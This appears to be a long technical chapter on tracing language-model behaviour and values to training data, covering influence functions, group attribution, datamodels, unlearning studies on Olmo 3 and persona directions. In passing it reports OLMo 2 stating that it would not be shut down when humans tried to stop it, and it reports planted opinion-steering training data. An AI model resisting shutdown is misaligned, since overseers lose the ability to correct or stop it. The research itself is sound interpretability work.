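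TrackStar estimates curvature from the gradients themselves, assuming that curvature is high in directions where gradients tend to be large. This estimate only loosely matches the true Hessian. TrackStar also includes the queries' gradients in the estimate to reduce the weight of directions that would otherwise dominate every score.

K-FAC stays closest to the Hessian. It starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation of the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and ignores all interactions between layers. Within each layer, it assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients arriving at the outputs. This lets it replace each layer's matrix with two much smaller ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two matrices have about 34 million entries in total, instead of 281 trillion. EK-FAC corrects some of the error from the independence assumption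 with one more pass over the data, but Sindlinger and colleagues found that its scores correlated with K-FAC's at 0.97 or more.

In the experiments, all three methods also compress the gradients with random projections and scale them to the same length. Scaling stops a few documents with very large gradients from topping every ranking, but it discards the size of each document's gradient, which is part of what the original formula measures.

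### Cost and accuracy

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, measured how much accuracy these shortcuts lose. They trained copies of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 100 random halves of a Wikipedia-based corpus, then used each method to predict which halves would produce models that did better on a query. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, the storage for training gradients, and the time to score 487 queries.

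| Method | Correlation | Storage (GiB) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.15 seconds |
| Gradient similarity | 0.06 | 575 | 210 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 575 | 241 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, small index | 0.21 | 17 | 26 seconds |
| LoRIF, large index | 0.34 | 511 | 287 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 | 20 hours |

LoGRA, like TrackStar, stores compressed gradients and estimates curvature from them. LoGRA and gradient similarity used gradients of the same size, so the large difference between their results came from including curvature. EK-FAC was the most accurate but has to recompute every training gradient for each batch of queries.

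LoRIF stores gradients in less space. The gradient of one layer for one example is a grid of numbers, and LoRIF approximates it as a column multiplied by a row, so a 100 by 100 grid takes 200 numbers instead of 10,000. LoRIF also keeps only the directions of highest curvature. The space saved allows a finer grid, which usually improves accuracy by more than the approximation reduces it.

Li and colleagues applied LoRIF to models of up to 70 billion parameters and up to 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. For Olmo 3 7B and 2.2 million examples, building the index took about 70 hours on one GPU, and scoring 1,000 queries took between 36 seconds and 8 minutes. At the same rate, indexing the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mixture would take more than four years on one GPU, or about 40 hours on a thousand. A large developer could afford that, but nobody has shown how accurate the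 scores would be.

Retraining checks require too much compute well before that point. For the larger models, Li and colleagues instead trained the finished model for one more step on the highest-scoring examples and measured whether the reply became more probable. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge how relevant the top example was to each query. For Olmo 3, it rated 18% of LoRIF's top examples and 32% of LoGRA's as completely irrelevant. For a question about groups of matrices, LoGRA's top example was a refusal to reveal Wonder Woman's Amazon password.

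Relevance and influence can also differ. Searching by similarity of activations found more relevant examples than LoGRA did, but training on them raised the reply's probability only about a quarter as much. A convincing list of sources is therefore weak evidence that the method has found causes.

### Recovering sentences with a known property

Sindlinger and colleagues (November 2026) tested influence functions on properties whose sources they knew. They used a parser or a word list to find the sentences in a corpus with a certain grammatical pattern. Then they trained one GPT-2-type model on the whole corpus and another without those sentences. They kept the test items that only the first model got right, reasoning that it had learned these from the removed sentences.

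Each item pairs an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one. The researchers ranked five million training sentences by their influence on the acceptable sentence minus their influence on the unacceptable one, and checked how many of the top ten had the pattern. The table gives results, in percent, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Accuracy is the share of all test items a model got right, given for models trained with and without the removed sentences.

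| Pattern | Acceptable / unacceptable | Accuracy with / without | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1 / 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Words that need a negative or similar context | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0 / 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Question word and its noun | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7 / 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
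| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0 / 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, a sentence counted as a hit if it named both entities. At most 35% of the top ten sentences were hits for the model trained on the general corpus, and at most 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. Random picks would almost never include a sentence that names both entities of a given fact, so even these low figures show that the methods detect something.

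BM25, the word-counting formula, scored 100% on reflexives, beating every influence method. Reflexives are easy for BM25 because the two versions of an item differ only in words such as "himself" and "herself", and it returns sentences containing the right one. It did about as well as K-FAC on question words and worse than the best influence method on the other two patterns and on facts.

These figures are imprecise. The parser-based filter for question words found only 62% of the sentences with that pattern, and only 62% of the sentences it selected had the pattern, so some hits were counted as misses and some misses as hits. The choice of test items is also noisy. For reflexives, there were 354 items that only the full model got right and 103 that only the model without reflexives got right. Chance probably accounts for many of the 103, and so for some of the 354. The researchers trained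 each model once, and the largest had about 356 million parameters.

### What the other sentences had in common

Many highly ranked sentences without the pattern were still related to it. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help, since it also links a pronoun to an earlier noun. For "anymore", a related sentence might contain a negative but no word like "anymore".

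The results for facts were similar. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, for instance Paris without France, and 19% named both. An overlapping 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to gradient scaling, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. A few sentences stated the same relation for a different entity, such as the capital of Germany.

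In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues used influence functions to find sentences that lacked a grammatical pattern but seemed to help a model learn it. Across 15 patterns, removing these sentences and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random, so the sentences may be real causes of what the model learned. The retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, although the corpora were no larger than about 100 million tokens.

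K-FAC's ranking probably partly measures shared wording. In the largest model, 96% of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC retrieved contained the same reflexive as the query, such as "himself" rather than "themselves", and 89% of the quantifier sentences contained the same quantifier. K-FAC's precision on reflexives and question words was also only slightly higher for items the model had learned from the removed sentences than for items it hadn't learned.

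### Values have no single marker

Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that appear in particular sentences and that a filter can find. Caution about lending to relatives isn't tied to particular sentences, and no word list would separate the pages that express it from the rest. Researchers therefore can't calculate precision for values in the same way, and the 86% precision for one grammatical pattern doesn't show how well the method would trace caution.

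Facts are a closer comparison to values, because models seem to learn facts from scattered mentions as well as direct statements. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points. If values behave similarly, the top ten documents for a cautious reply might mostly mention brothers or loans, regardless of what they recommend.

It might help to compare two replies, as it did for reflexives, by subtracting a document's influence on a generous reply from its influence on a cautious one. But "Only lend what you can afford to lose" and "Give him whatever he needs" differ in nearly every word, so the difference in influence would reflect wording as well as caution. Using many pairs with varied wording would reduce this problem but not remove it.

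*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes a test closer to tracing values. The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and tested whether attribution methods could find them. The methods did substantially worse when the harmless set included safe replies to similar prompts, such as refusals of toxic requests. Forum threads can be similar in the same way, since one that warns against lending to a brother shares its topic with one that recommends it. Simpler tools, such as a language model that classifies each example directly, sometimes matched or beat the attribution methods.

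Li and colleagues found a more promising case in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. LoRIF and LoGRA both ranked the same example first for many queries on sensitive subjects, including the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a legal case about negligence. In it, a user asks for a hostile monologue about LGBTQ+ people, set in an imagined future, and the assistant adds a disclaimer and complies. Ranking by activation similarity never put this example first for these queries. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to add a disclaimer and comply, and did the same elsewhere.

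If Li and colleagues are right, influence functions can connect a general disposition to a training example on another subject, which text search would miss. But an example might rank first for many queries only because its gradient is unusual. Removing the example, retraining the model and asking the same questions would help decide between these explanations, but they don't report doing this.

### What the damped formula estimates

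The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is true of a large language model. Developers stop training early, many parameter settings fit the data about equally well, and the curvature is zero or negative in some directions, so the Hessian may have no inverse.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested influence estimates on image classifiers and other networks. The estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep, wide ones, and they depended on training settings and on which test examples the researchers chose. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined such experiments, including the procedures for checking the estimates, which could make a sound estimate look fragile if they were poor.

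*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) is the main reply. In practice, researchers add a constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction so that an inverse exists. According to Bae and colleagues, the damped formula estimates what would happen if someone took the trained model and increased its loss on one example, while penalising any change in its other predictions or its parameters. This differs from the effect of removing the example.

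In the ten-number example, heavy damping (λ = 1) doubles the curvature from 1 to 2 and halves the predicted fall in the mean to 0.45. If we remove the 10 but add a penalty of ½(m − 1)² for moving away from the old mean, the mean falls by 0.47. The damped prediction is close to this, but it is less than half the actual fall when the 10 is removed without a penalty.

Bae and colleagues divided the gap between influence scores and retraining into five parts. Three arise because the two methods measure different things: retraining starts from random parameters instead of the trained ones, it has no penalty for moving away from the trained ones, and a model that hadn't finished training keeps changing for reasons unrelated to the missing example. The other two are true errors, which come from treating the change as linear and from solving the equations approximately. For most networks, these errors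 were at least ten times smaller than the first three parts. *Steering by Influence* (2026) restates this conclusion, describing the damped score as the exact influence on a different object.

This answers the objection that the scores are meaningless, and the changed question may serve just as well for finding mislabelled examples. It is much less suited to tracing provenance, because an assistant that never trained on the family-advice forum might have ended up with quite different parameters, whereas the damped score describes only a small adjustment to the existing assistant.

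*Distributional Training Data Attribution* provides a defence that doesn't need a single lowest point. It follows a nudge from one example through training. If r is the accumulated effect of the example on the parameters and η is the size of each training step, then on average:

next r = (1 − ηH) × r + η × gradient of the example

Each training step shrinks the example's earlier effect on the parameters, r, faster in directions of high curvature, and training on the example again adds to it. These two changes balance when r equals the influence function, H⁻¹ × gradient, where H is the Hessian. But they balance only if the model keeps training on the example. In pretraining, a model may train on a forum thread only once or a few times, so the thread's effect may depend heavily on when that happened.

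Other methods follow the recorded steps of a training run instead of relying on the final parameters. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that these methods usually assume a simpler training rule than AdamW, the rule developers use, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Correcting this raised the correlation between the predicted and true effects of skipping an example from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at one setting. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation after correction ranged from 0.28 at the largest step size to 0.67 at the smallest.

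In their experiments on small image classifiers, influence estimates also became less accurate as more training steps followed the example. Both findings are a problem for tracing pretraining text, because most pretraining documents are used long before training ends.

### Different runs, different scores

An influence score describes one trained model, and another training run on the same data might give the same document a different score. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) showed this in *f-INE* with a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. When they swapped the order of two examples, one of them went from a high influence score to a much lower one. Three common attribution methods also picked out rather different sets of influential examples when they reshuffled the data.

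Averaging over runs helps, but it can hide differences that matter. Panda and colleagues imagine two training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise changes nothing. The average effect is the same. A developer who trains once would care more about the first, and one who trains many models and keeps the best would care more about the second.

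*Distributional Training Data Attribution* therefore compares the full distribution of results across training runs with and without an example. In a small curve-fitting task, removing the example that most affected the spread left the average prediction nearly the same but made predictions vary much more between runs. A different example had the largest effect on the average. A community could affect values in a similar way. Without the family-advice forum, assistants might be just as cautious on average, but some runs might produce a very cautious assistant and others a reckless one.

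Panda and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test of how easily someone could tell from the finished model whether a set of examples was in its training data. If the results with and without the set form two bell curves of equal width, the influence μ is the distance between their centres divided by their standard deviation. Suppose removing a forum lowers the average caution score from 0.55 to 0.53. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.02, μ has a magnitude of 1, and an observer shown one model could guess correctly whether the forum was included 69% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the magnitude is 0.2 and the observer would be right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

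Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs. Panda and colleagues estimate it in a single run by comparing gradients at each step with and without the examples. The method requires access to the model throughout training and assumes that variation between steps is a good guide to variation between runs.

Li and colleagues checked influence scores against repeated retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 1,024 passages, removed 50 of them one at a time, and repeated everything with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 runs in total. Averaged over the seeds, LoRIF's scores correlated at 0.40 with the true effects of removal, and LoGRA's at 0.36. A good deal of error remains after this averaging, so randomness between runs isn't the only source.

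The rankings were more useful for separating the top of the list from the bottom. In a second experiment on the full corpus of about 233,000 passages, Li and colleagues removed the quarter that LoRIF ranked highest for a query and retrained the model. Its perplexity on the query, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rose by 13.1. When they removed the lowest-ranked quarter instead, perplexity fell by 4.2. Both models trained on the same amount of data, so the difference must come from which passages they removed. They tested only ten queries, all ordinary Wikipedia text.

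The most direct evidence for opinions comes from another experiment by Panda and colleagues. They planted examples in Llama 3.1 8B's fine-tuning data that were designed to steer its opinions, and their method reliably identified them. Finding the source of an assistant's caution would be harder, because nobody wrote the forum's threads to steer a model.

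## From single documents to whole communities

Dagli and colleagues gave OLMo 2 7B the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will", and the model wrote that it would not be silenced or stopped. Their attribution method traced this response to legal advice for US federal contractors on preparing for a government shutdown. The advice shares an expression with the prompt but is not a plausible source of the model's defiance. Such accidental overlap in wording can easily determine a single document's score.

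Even an accurate score for one page wouldn't show how a forum with 100,000 pages affected the model. An investigator needs a score for the whole forum, and the obvious method is to add up the scores of its pages. Influence functions seem to allow this, because they treat the effect of removing several documents as the sum of the effects of removing each one.

### Why the sum can be wrong

Suppose the model again learns the mean of ten numbers, but now five are 10 and five are 0, so the mean is 5. The gradient for each 10 is 5 − 10 = −5 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing one 10 lowers the mean by 0.5. Adding the predictions for all five 10s gives a drop of 2.5. But removing all five leaves only 0s, so the mean actually falls by 5.

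The sum is too small because it adds up the effects of removing each 10 while the other four are still there. Removing them one at a time lowers the mean by 0.56, 0.69, 0.89, 1.19 and finally 1.67. The last removal lowers the mean three times as much as the first because the other 10s are already gone.

Removing half the numbers also removes half the curvature, and dividing the predicted 2.5 by the remaining half gives the correct 5. For a mean, this works whatever share s of the data an investigator removes:

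actual change = summed influence / (1 − s)

A forum that supplies one page in 10,000 would then cause an error of only 0.01%. But language models have many parameters, and most of a corpus has no bearing on how a model treats loans between brothers. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) derives the correction for removing copies of one example from a simple classifier. In that case, s is approximately the copies' share of the curvature in the direction they push the parameters, so it is large when little other data pushes the same way.

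Something similar probably holds for forums. Suppose two forums have the same summed score, but one supplies 80% of the text that constrains the model on its subject and the other supplies 10%. The correction multiplies the first score by 5 and the second by about 1.1. Summing would rank the forums equally, but removing the first would have 4.5 times the effect of removing the second.

Koh and colleagues found that such errors mostly left the ranking of groups intact in simple models. They trained logistic regression classifiers on five datasets, including hospital records and emails, and built 1,700 groups from each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. To make the test hard, they built most groups from similar examples. The predicted and actual effects of removing a group had rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, though the predictions were usually too small. They also constructed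 artificial data on which the predicted effect had the wrong sign, so this agreement isn't guaranteed.

One of their case studies resembles the problem of tracing communities. They grouped the sentences in a language dataset by writer, and the summed scores correlated with the real effects of removing each person's work at 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre. The number of examples a person had written did not predict that person's influence. Some people's work improved the classifier on one genre and made it worse on another. Likewise, a large forum may matter less than a small one, and a forum's influence may differ from one value to another.

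Sums are less reliable for neural networks. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* tested groups of similar examples on six combinations of dataset and model, the largest a small image network. The rank correlation between summed influence and the effect of retraining ranged from strong to nearly zero. The paper's proposed remedy adds a term for every pair of examples in the group:

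estimated effect = sum of influences + ½ × sum over pairs of (1/N²) × uᵢᵀ H uⱼ

Here N is the number of training examples, uᵢ is the parameter shift the formula estimates for example i before dividing by N, and H is the curvature of whatever the investigator is measuring. A pair's term is large and positive when both examples shift the measurement in the same way. Including these terms raised the correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67.

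This corrects only one of the two errors, because it accounts for curvature in the measurement but not for the curvature lost from the training data by removing the group. If the measurement in the five-and-five example is the mean itself, it has no curvature, and the prediction stays at 2.5. If the measurement is the loss on another 10, removing the group raises it by 37.5, but the sum predicts 12.5, and adding the pair terms raises the prediction only to 15.6. An older correction, which refines only the estimated parameter shift, was unstable in the same tests.

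Summing influence scores also works poorly for choosing training data. In the same paper, the researchers picked 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000 to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B for each of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for a random choice and 66.9 with the pair terms. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model answered 19% correctly after training on the highest-influence examples and 47% after training on random ones. Examples with high scores tend to resemble each other, so many of them add little. A forum whose near-identical threads fill the top of an influence ranking could therefore contribute less than the ranking suggests.

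### Learning from subsets of the data

Another approach is to score groups without starting from documents. A datamodel is a formula that predicts a model's behaviour from a list of the groups in its training data. Researchers usually fit it by training many models on random subsets of the groups and measuring each model's behaviour. The simplest version adds up a fixed contribution from each group present.

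This version misses redundancy between communities, such as forums A and B in the earlier example. The value score was 0.40 without either forum and 0.60 with one or both. An additive datamodel fitted to all four combinations has a baseline of 0.45 and gives each forum a contribution of 0.10. It predicts that removing A from the full corpus would lower the score by 0.10, but the score would not change.

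Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, use sums of products instead. If a and b are 1 when a forum is present and 0 when it is absent, one such formula fits A and B exactly:

score = 0.60 − 0.20 × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A product formula needs only twenty factors to represent twenty interchangeable forums. Using a separate term for every combination of those forums would require more than a million terms, far too many to estimate. A product formula can also represent groups of forums that have an effect only in combination, and once fitted, it gives removal effects and Shapley values without further training.

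Heidari and colleagues tested this on small models that learned chains of arithmetic steps from 24 groups of examples, some redundant and some useful only together. They trained a new model on each of 1,024 subsets of these groups, out of 16.8 million possible, and their best formula then had 89% less error than the additive one. They designed this task to have strong interactions, so it favours their method. The improvement was smaller when they fine-tuned a model on facts, with the share of variation explained rising from 57.9% to 66.8%.

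Studying twenty-four communities would be useful, but training even 512 versions of a model the size of Olmo 3 is infeasible. STRIDE, the method Dagli and colleagues used for the shutdown example, is meant to get the same information from one finished model. It assigns the training documents to overlapping random subsets and learns a small correction for each subset. Each correction uses the model's activations to shift its predictions roughly as extra training on that subset would. Dagli and colleagues train the corrections to improve predictions of the subset's own text, leave predictions of other text unchanged, and have effects that add up across subsets.

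To explain a reply, STRIDE applies each correction and records how the loss on the reply changes. This gives one measurement per subset:

y ≈ M × w

The vector y holds the measurements, M is a table recording which documents are in which subset, and w holds the unknown score of each document. There are far more documents than measurements, so STRIDE looks for a solution in which most scores are zero. Laboratories do something similar when they pool blood samples and test the pools to find the few infected samples. If about 50 of 11.4 million documents matter, in theory around 600 subsets should be enough. Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 in their largest experiment.

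On models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE's predictions for subsets of the pretraining data correlated with the reference results at 0.16 to 0.18. The other methods tested did worse, including the gradient method LoGRA at 0.11 to 0.13. STRIDE took about 10 hours for the largest model instead of an estimated 52. Its correlations were still below 0.2, which leaves most of the differences between subsets unexplained.

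Searching for a few important documents also works poorly for values. An assistant's caution about money probably comes from a great many pages, each with a tiny effect, whereas a quotation might come from 50. An investigator could perhaps skip the search by learning one correction per forum and measuring its effect directly. Dagli and colleagues don't report trying this, and the corrections would still imitate extra training on a forum's text rather than training without it.

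### A map of Olmo 3's training data

Matlin and colleagues made the largest attempt to attribute behaviour to whole regions of a pretraining corpus, using Olmo 3 7B. They considered scores for individual documents too noisy to interpret, so they averaged them over 576 bins, each combining a topic and a format.

They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, for a total of 5.68 million, or about 0.5% of the documents they had sorted. Seventeen bins had fewer than 10,000 documents. Sampling in proportion to the corpus would have drawn almost no documents from many bins, because the largest bin, academic writing on science and technology, has about 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest.

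The researchers scored each document with TrackStar, the gradient method that estimates curvature from the gradients themselves. They computed the documents' gradients on the pretrained model and the test questions' gradients on the finished assistant, which follows instructions better. The score for a bin is the average over its documents and over all the questions in a test:

bin score = average over documents of (average over questions of the TrackStar score)

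They then converted each bin's score on a test to the number of standard deviations above or below the average bin score for that test. The four tests were SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations; ARC-Challenge, which covers school science; and the social science and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) parts of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Using these tests let them compare social with scientific subjects, and reasoning with knowledge.

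SocialIQA's scores across the 576 bins correlated only weakly with those of the other three tests, at 0.06, 0.09 and 0.22. The other three correlated with one another at up to 0.86, and the paper gives both 0.53 and 0.76 as their lowest correlation. Those three tests drew most heavily on documentation, while SocialIQA drew on a wider range of bins, including customer support and question-and-answer forums.

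The bin for customer support about literature scored highest for SocialIQA, at 16 standard deviations above average. It is mostly short, conversational questions and answers about book clubs, and it scored well below average for both parts of MMLU. The bin for social life in question-and-answer forums, which would include the family-advice forum, came ninth. Seven bins of manuals, legal notices and structured data, on subjects such as industry and health, ranked between the two.

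Industrial documentation ranked second for SocialIQA, though it seems unlikely to teach a model about tact. It ranked first for each of the other three tests, so it may support something all four share, such as answering multiple-choice questions. An investigator who looked only at the SocialIQA ranking could mistake it for a source of social understanding.

### Checking the map by unlearning

A high score doesn't prove that the model needed the text. Matlin and colleagues therefore used unlearning, which trains a finished model to become worse at predicting chosen documents while staying good at others. Each step of their method follows the direction:

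gradient for text to keep / its length − gradient for text to forget / its length

Dividing by the lengths stops either goal from dominating the other. The text to keep came from the other 23 topics. Training normally stopped once the model predicted the chosen documents no better than the original model predicted scrambled versions of them.

For each of the 24 topics, the researchers made the pretrained model forget either the 200 documents with the most influence on a test or 200 random documents from the same topic. They did this with three random seeds, giving 72 comparisons per test. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost when it forgot the influential documents.

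| Test | Median extra loss (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The result is clear for SocialIQA but weak for MMLU STEM, where one statistical test detected a difference and another didn't. The method found no reliable effect for MMLU social sciences, and for ARC-Challenge the influential documents did slightly less damage than random ones.

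Even the SocialIQA result calls for some caution, because scores on that test seem to drop easily under unlearning. When the researchers unlearned documents chosen for their influence on ARC-Challenge, scores fell by an average of 0.3 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.8 on SocialIQA. Comparing with the unlearning of random documents corrects for some of this general damage, but unlearning influential documents of any kind might cause more of it than unlearning random ones.

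The comparison also provides little evidence about the map itself, because both sets of documents came from the same topic. It tests whether the scores picked out the right documents within a topic, not whether they ranked the topics correctly. Other results suggest that the topic rankings were unreliable. Industrial text contained the top bin for both parts of MMLU, yet forgetting it did little damage to either.

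A further experiment used ToMBench, which tests whether a model understands what other people think and feel. Making the model forget text about social life lowered its accuracy on questions about hints, social blunders and strange behaviour by 12 points on the main measure and 24 on another. Making it forget science text had almost no effect. This is good evidence that text about social life matters for such questions, but the influence scores had ranked that topic only in the middle. Across all 24 topics, the correlation between the influence ranking and the damage from unlearning was about zero.

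### What changes when the question is about values

All four main tests have right answers, and a model can know how a generous person would feel without favouring generosity. Matlin and colleagues also scored tests of moral judgement and social bias, which come closer to values. But these too mostly measure whether a model recognises the answer people expect. On one of them, ETHICS, the model was right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even after the researchers left out the questions about justice.

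The bins these tests pointed to weren't specific to morality either. In one comparison, documentation about politics scored above average on all twelve social, moral and related tests, by a mean of 3.5 standard deviations, and it scored 3.6 on the science tests used as controls. The researchers ran no unlearning experiments on the moral tests, so it is unclear whether the model's moral judgements depended on any of this text.

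A bin may also combine communities that have opposite effects. Suppose the bin for social life in question-and-answer forums holds equal numbers of pages from two sites. Each page from the first site raises the caution score by 2 units, and each page from the second lowers it by 2. The bin's average is zero, so the map would show no effect although both sites change the score. Splitting the corpus too finely can also hide effects, because interchangeable forums like A and B each have a removal effect of zero. A careful study would therefore score both single forums and groups of similar ones.

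Even sampling gives a small bin as much weight as a large one. This is the right choice for asking what kind of text helps most per page, but a community's total contribution also depends on how many pages it wrote:

total score = average score per page × number of pages

The corpus has about 34,000 documents of customer support about literature and 44 million of academic writing on science and technology, so the academic bin could have an average score a thousand times smaller and still contribute more in total. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the bins by the amount of text, technical writing and tutorials made the largest contributions to SocialIQA. Developers also repeat some pages during training, so page counts should include the repeats.

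Unlearning creates a different problem, because it acts on a model that has already learned from everything. Suppose forums A and B both taught the model caution. Making it forget A's pages may also weaken the caution it learned from B, since the same parameters probably support both. B's pages would also be missing from the text the model is trained to retain, because B covers the same topic as A. A model trained from the start without A would still learn caution from B, so unlearning could show a large effect where the removal effect is zero. Unlearning could also miss an effect, if the model stops predicting the forum's wording but keeps the disposition.

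### A study designed for communities

Much of this would be fairly easy to fix. An investigator could group Olmo 3's training pages by web domain, and by subreddit where the address contains one, and add any scraped copies to the original community's pages. The most informative comparison would be between forums that share a subject and a format but disagree, such as two family-advice sites with opposite attitudes to lending. Topic and layout could not easily explain a difference in their scores.

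A well-funded group could manage the computation. Matlin and colleagues used the equivalent of about 37,000 hours on an H200, a powerful data-centre GPU. Computing gradients for the 5.68 million documents took roughly 20,000 of these hours, sorting the corpus into bins took 8,000, and unlearning took 6,000. At the same rate, computing gradients for 10,000 pages from one forum would take about 35 GPU-hours, and doing so for 200 forums would take about 7,000. The investigator would need a new sample, because the existing one probably contains too few pages from most individual forums. But stored gradients can be reused for any number of questions, and computing the gradients for six sets of test questions took only 20 GPU-hours.

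The questions would have to be about values. For each forced choice, such as whether to lend money to a brother, the investigator could compare a page's influence on several cautious replies and several generous ones, then average the difference over many questions. The replies would be matched for length and tone, and none would be refusals. Running the same procedure on replies that differ only in style, or only in whether they refuse, would reveal forums that score highly because they influence style or refusals rather than values. Repeating it on the model before and after post-training would show whether the ranking of forums changes.

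This would still produce only estimates, and the ToMBench result is a reason not to trust an unchecked ranking of sources. The best check would be to train small models on random subsets of perhaps 24 of the communities, with more than one seed for each subset, and fit a datamodel that allows for redundancy. The investigator could then compare the forums' influence scores with the measured effects of leaving them out. The models would have to be small enough to train hundreds of times but capable enough to give meaningful answers about lending to a brother, and it isn't clear that any size meets both conditions.

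## Tracing a trait through directions inside the model

An influence function scores training text against a particular reply, which has a subject and wording as well as an attitude. A page may therefore rank high for "Only lend what you can afford to lose" mainly because it contains the word "lend". To avoid this, an investigator can look for a direction in the model's activations that represents the attitude, and score the training text against that direction. The simplest version needs only one pass of each text through the model. Researchers have used such scores to find fine-tuning data that, according to retraining tests, caused a behaviour, but there is much less evidence that the method works for pretraining text.

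### Three ways to find a direction

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of several thousand activations. To find the persona directions in Olmo 3, Moskvoretskii and colleagues combined 20 questions with five phrasings of an instruction to show the trait, and contrasted the results with replies written under the opposite instruction. Another model scored each reply for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers dropped replies that failed on either. They then averaged the activations of the rest and subtracted:

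v = average activations with the trait − average activations with its opposite

The dot product of v with a text's activations measures how strongly the text shows the trait. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Suppose there are three numbers instead of thousands, and that cautious replies average (3, 5, 2) and generous ones (1, 5, 3). Then v, their difference, is (2, 0, −1). A forum thread with activations (2, 6, 1) scores 4 + 0 − 1 = 3, and one with (1, 6, 3) scores 2 + 0 − 3 = −1. The middle number, which might represent the subject of money, has no effect because its average is the same in both sets of replies.

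Subtraction removes only what the two sets share. If the cautious replies are also longer, or refuse more often, v will partly measure length or refusal. The direction also depends on how researchers prompt for the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that several prompting methods gave working directions, but each brought out a different aspect of the trait.

A linear probe is a classifier that separates labelled examples, such as cautious and generous replies, by learning one weight for each activation. The list of weights is the direction. Unlike a difference of averages, a probe can learn to give little weight to an activation that varies a lot for unrelated reasons.

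A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds directions without labeled data. It learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few features, each with its own direction, from a very large dictionary. The one in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* has 2.1 million features for GPT-4o and uses 64 of them at a time. Researchers then have to work out what a feature represents, usually from the texts that activate it most.

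Researchers test these directions by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it writes. If the replies then show more of the trait, the direction influences behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. But steering doesn't reveal which training text produced the direction.

### From influence to a dot product

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how a score based on a direction relates to an influence function. The ordinary formula multiplies the gradient of the query's loss by the inverse Hessian and the training example's gradient. Kowal and colleagues replace the query's loss with the strength of the trait in the model's activations on the query, v · a(query). With the sign set so that a positive score means the example strengthens the trait, this gives:

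Concept Influence = −∇(v · a(query))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

An example no longer scores highly just for making the words of one reply more probable. But the formula still needs gradients and the inverse Hessian, so it saves no time.

To simplify it, Kowal and colleagues first ignore curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix, as gradient similarity does. Each remaining gradient can be split into two parts: how the activations respond to the parameters, which a table J records, and how the trait or the loss responds to the activations. If g(z) is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the activations, the score becomes:

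−vᵀ J(query) J(z)ᵀ g(z)

The product of the two tables describes how a parameter change made for the training example carries over to the query. Kowal and colleagues also replace this product with the identity matrix, which leaves −v · g(z), an expression that no longer depends on the query.

The quantity −g(z) points in the direction the activations would have to move to make the training reply more probable. That is roughly the direction from the model's own reply to the training reply, so:

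projection difference = v · [a(training reply) − a(model's own reply)]

Earlier work on persona directions at Anthropic had already used this score. Leaving out the model's own reply gives the plain dot product, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter:

dot product = v · a(training reply)

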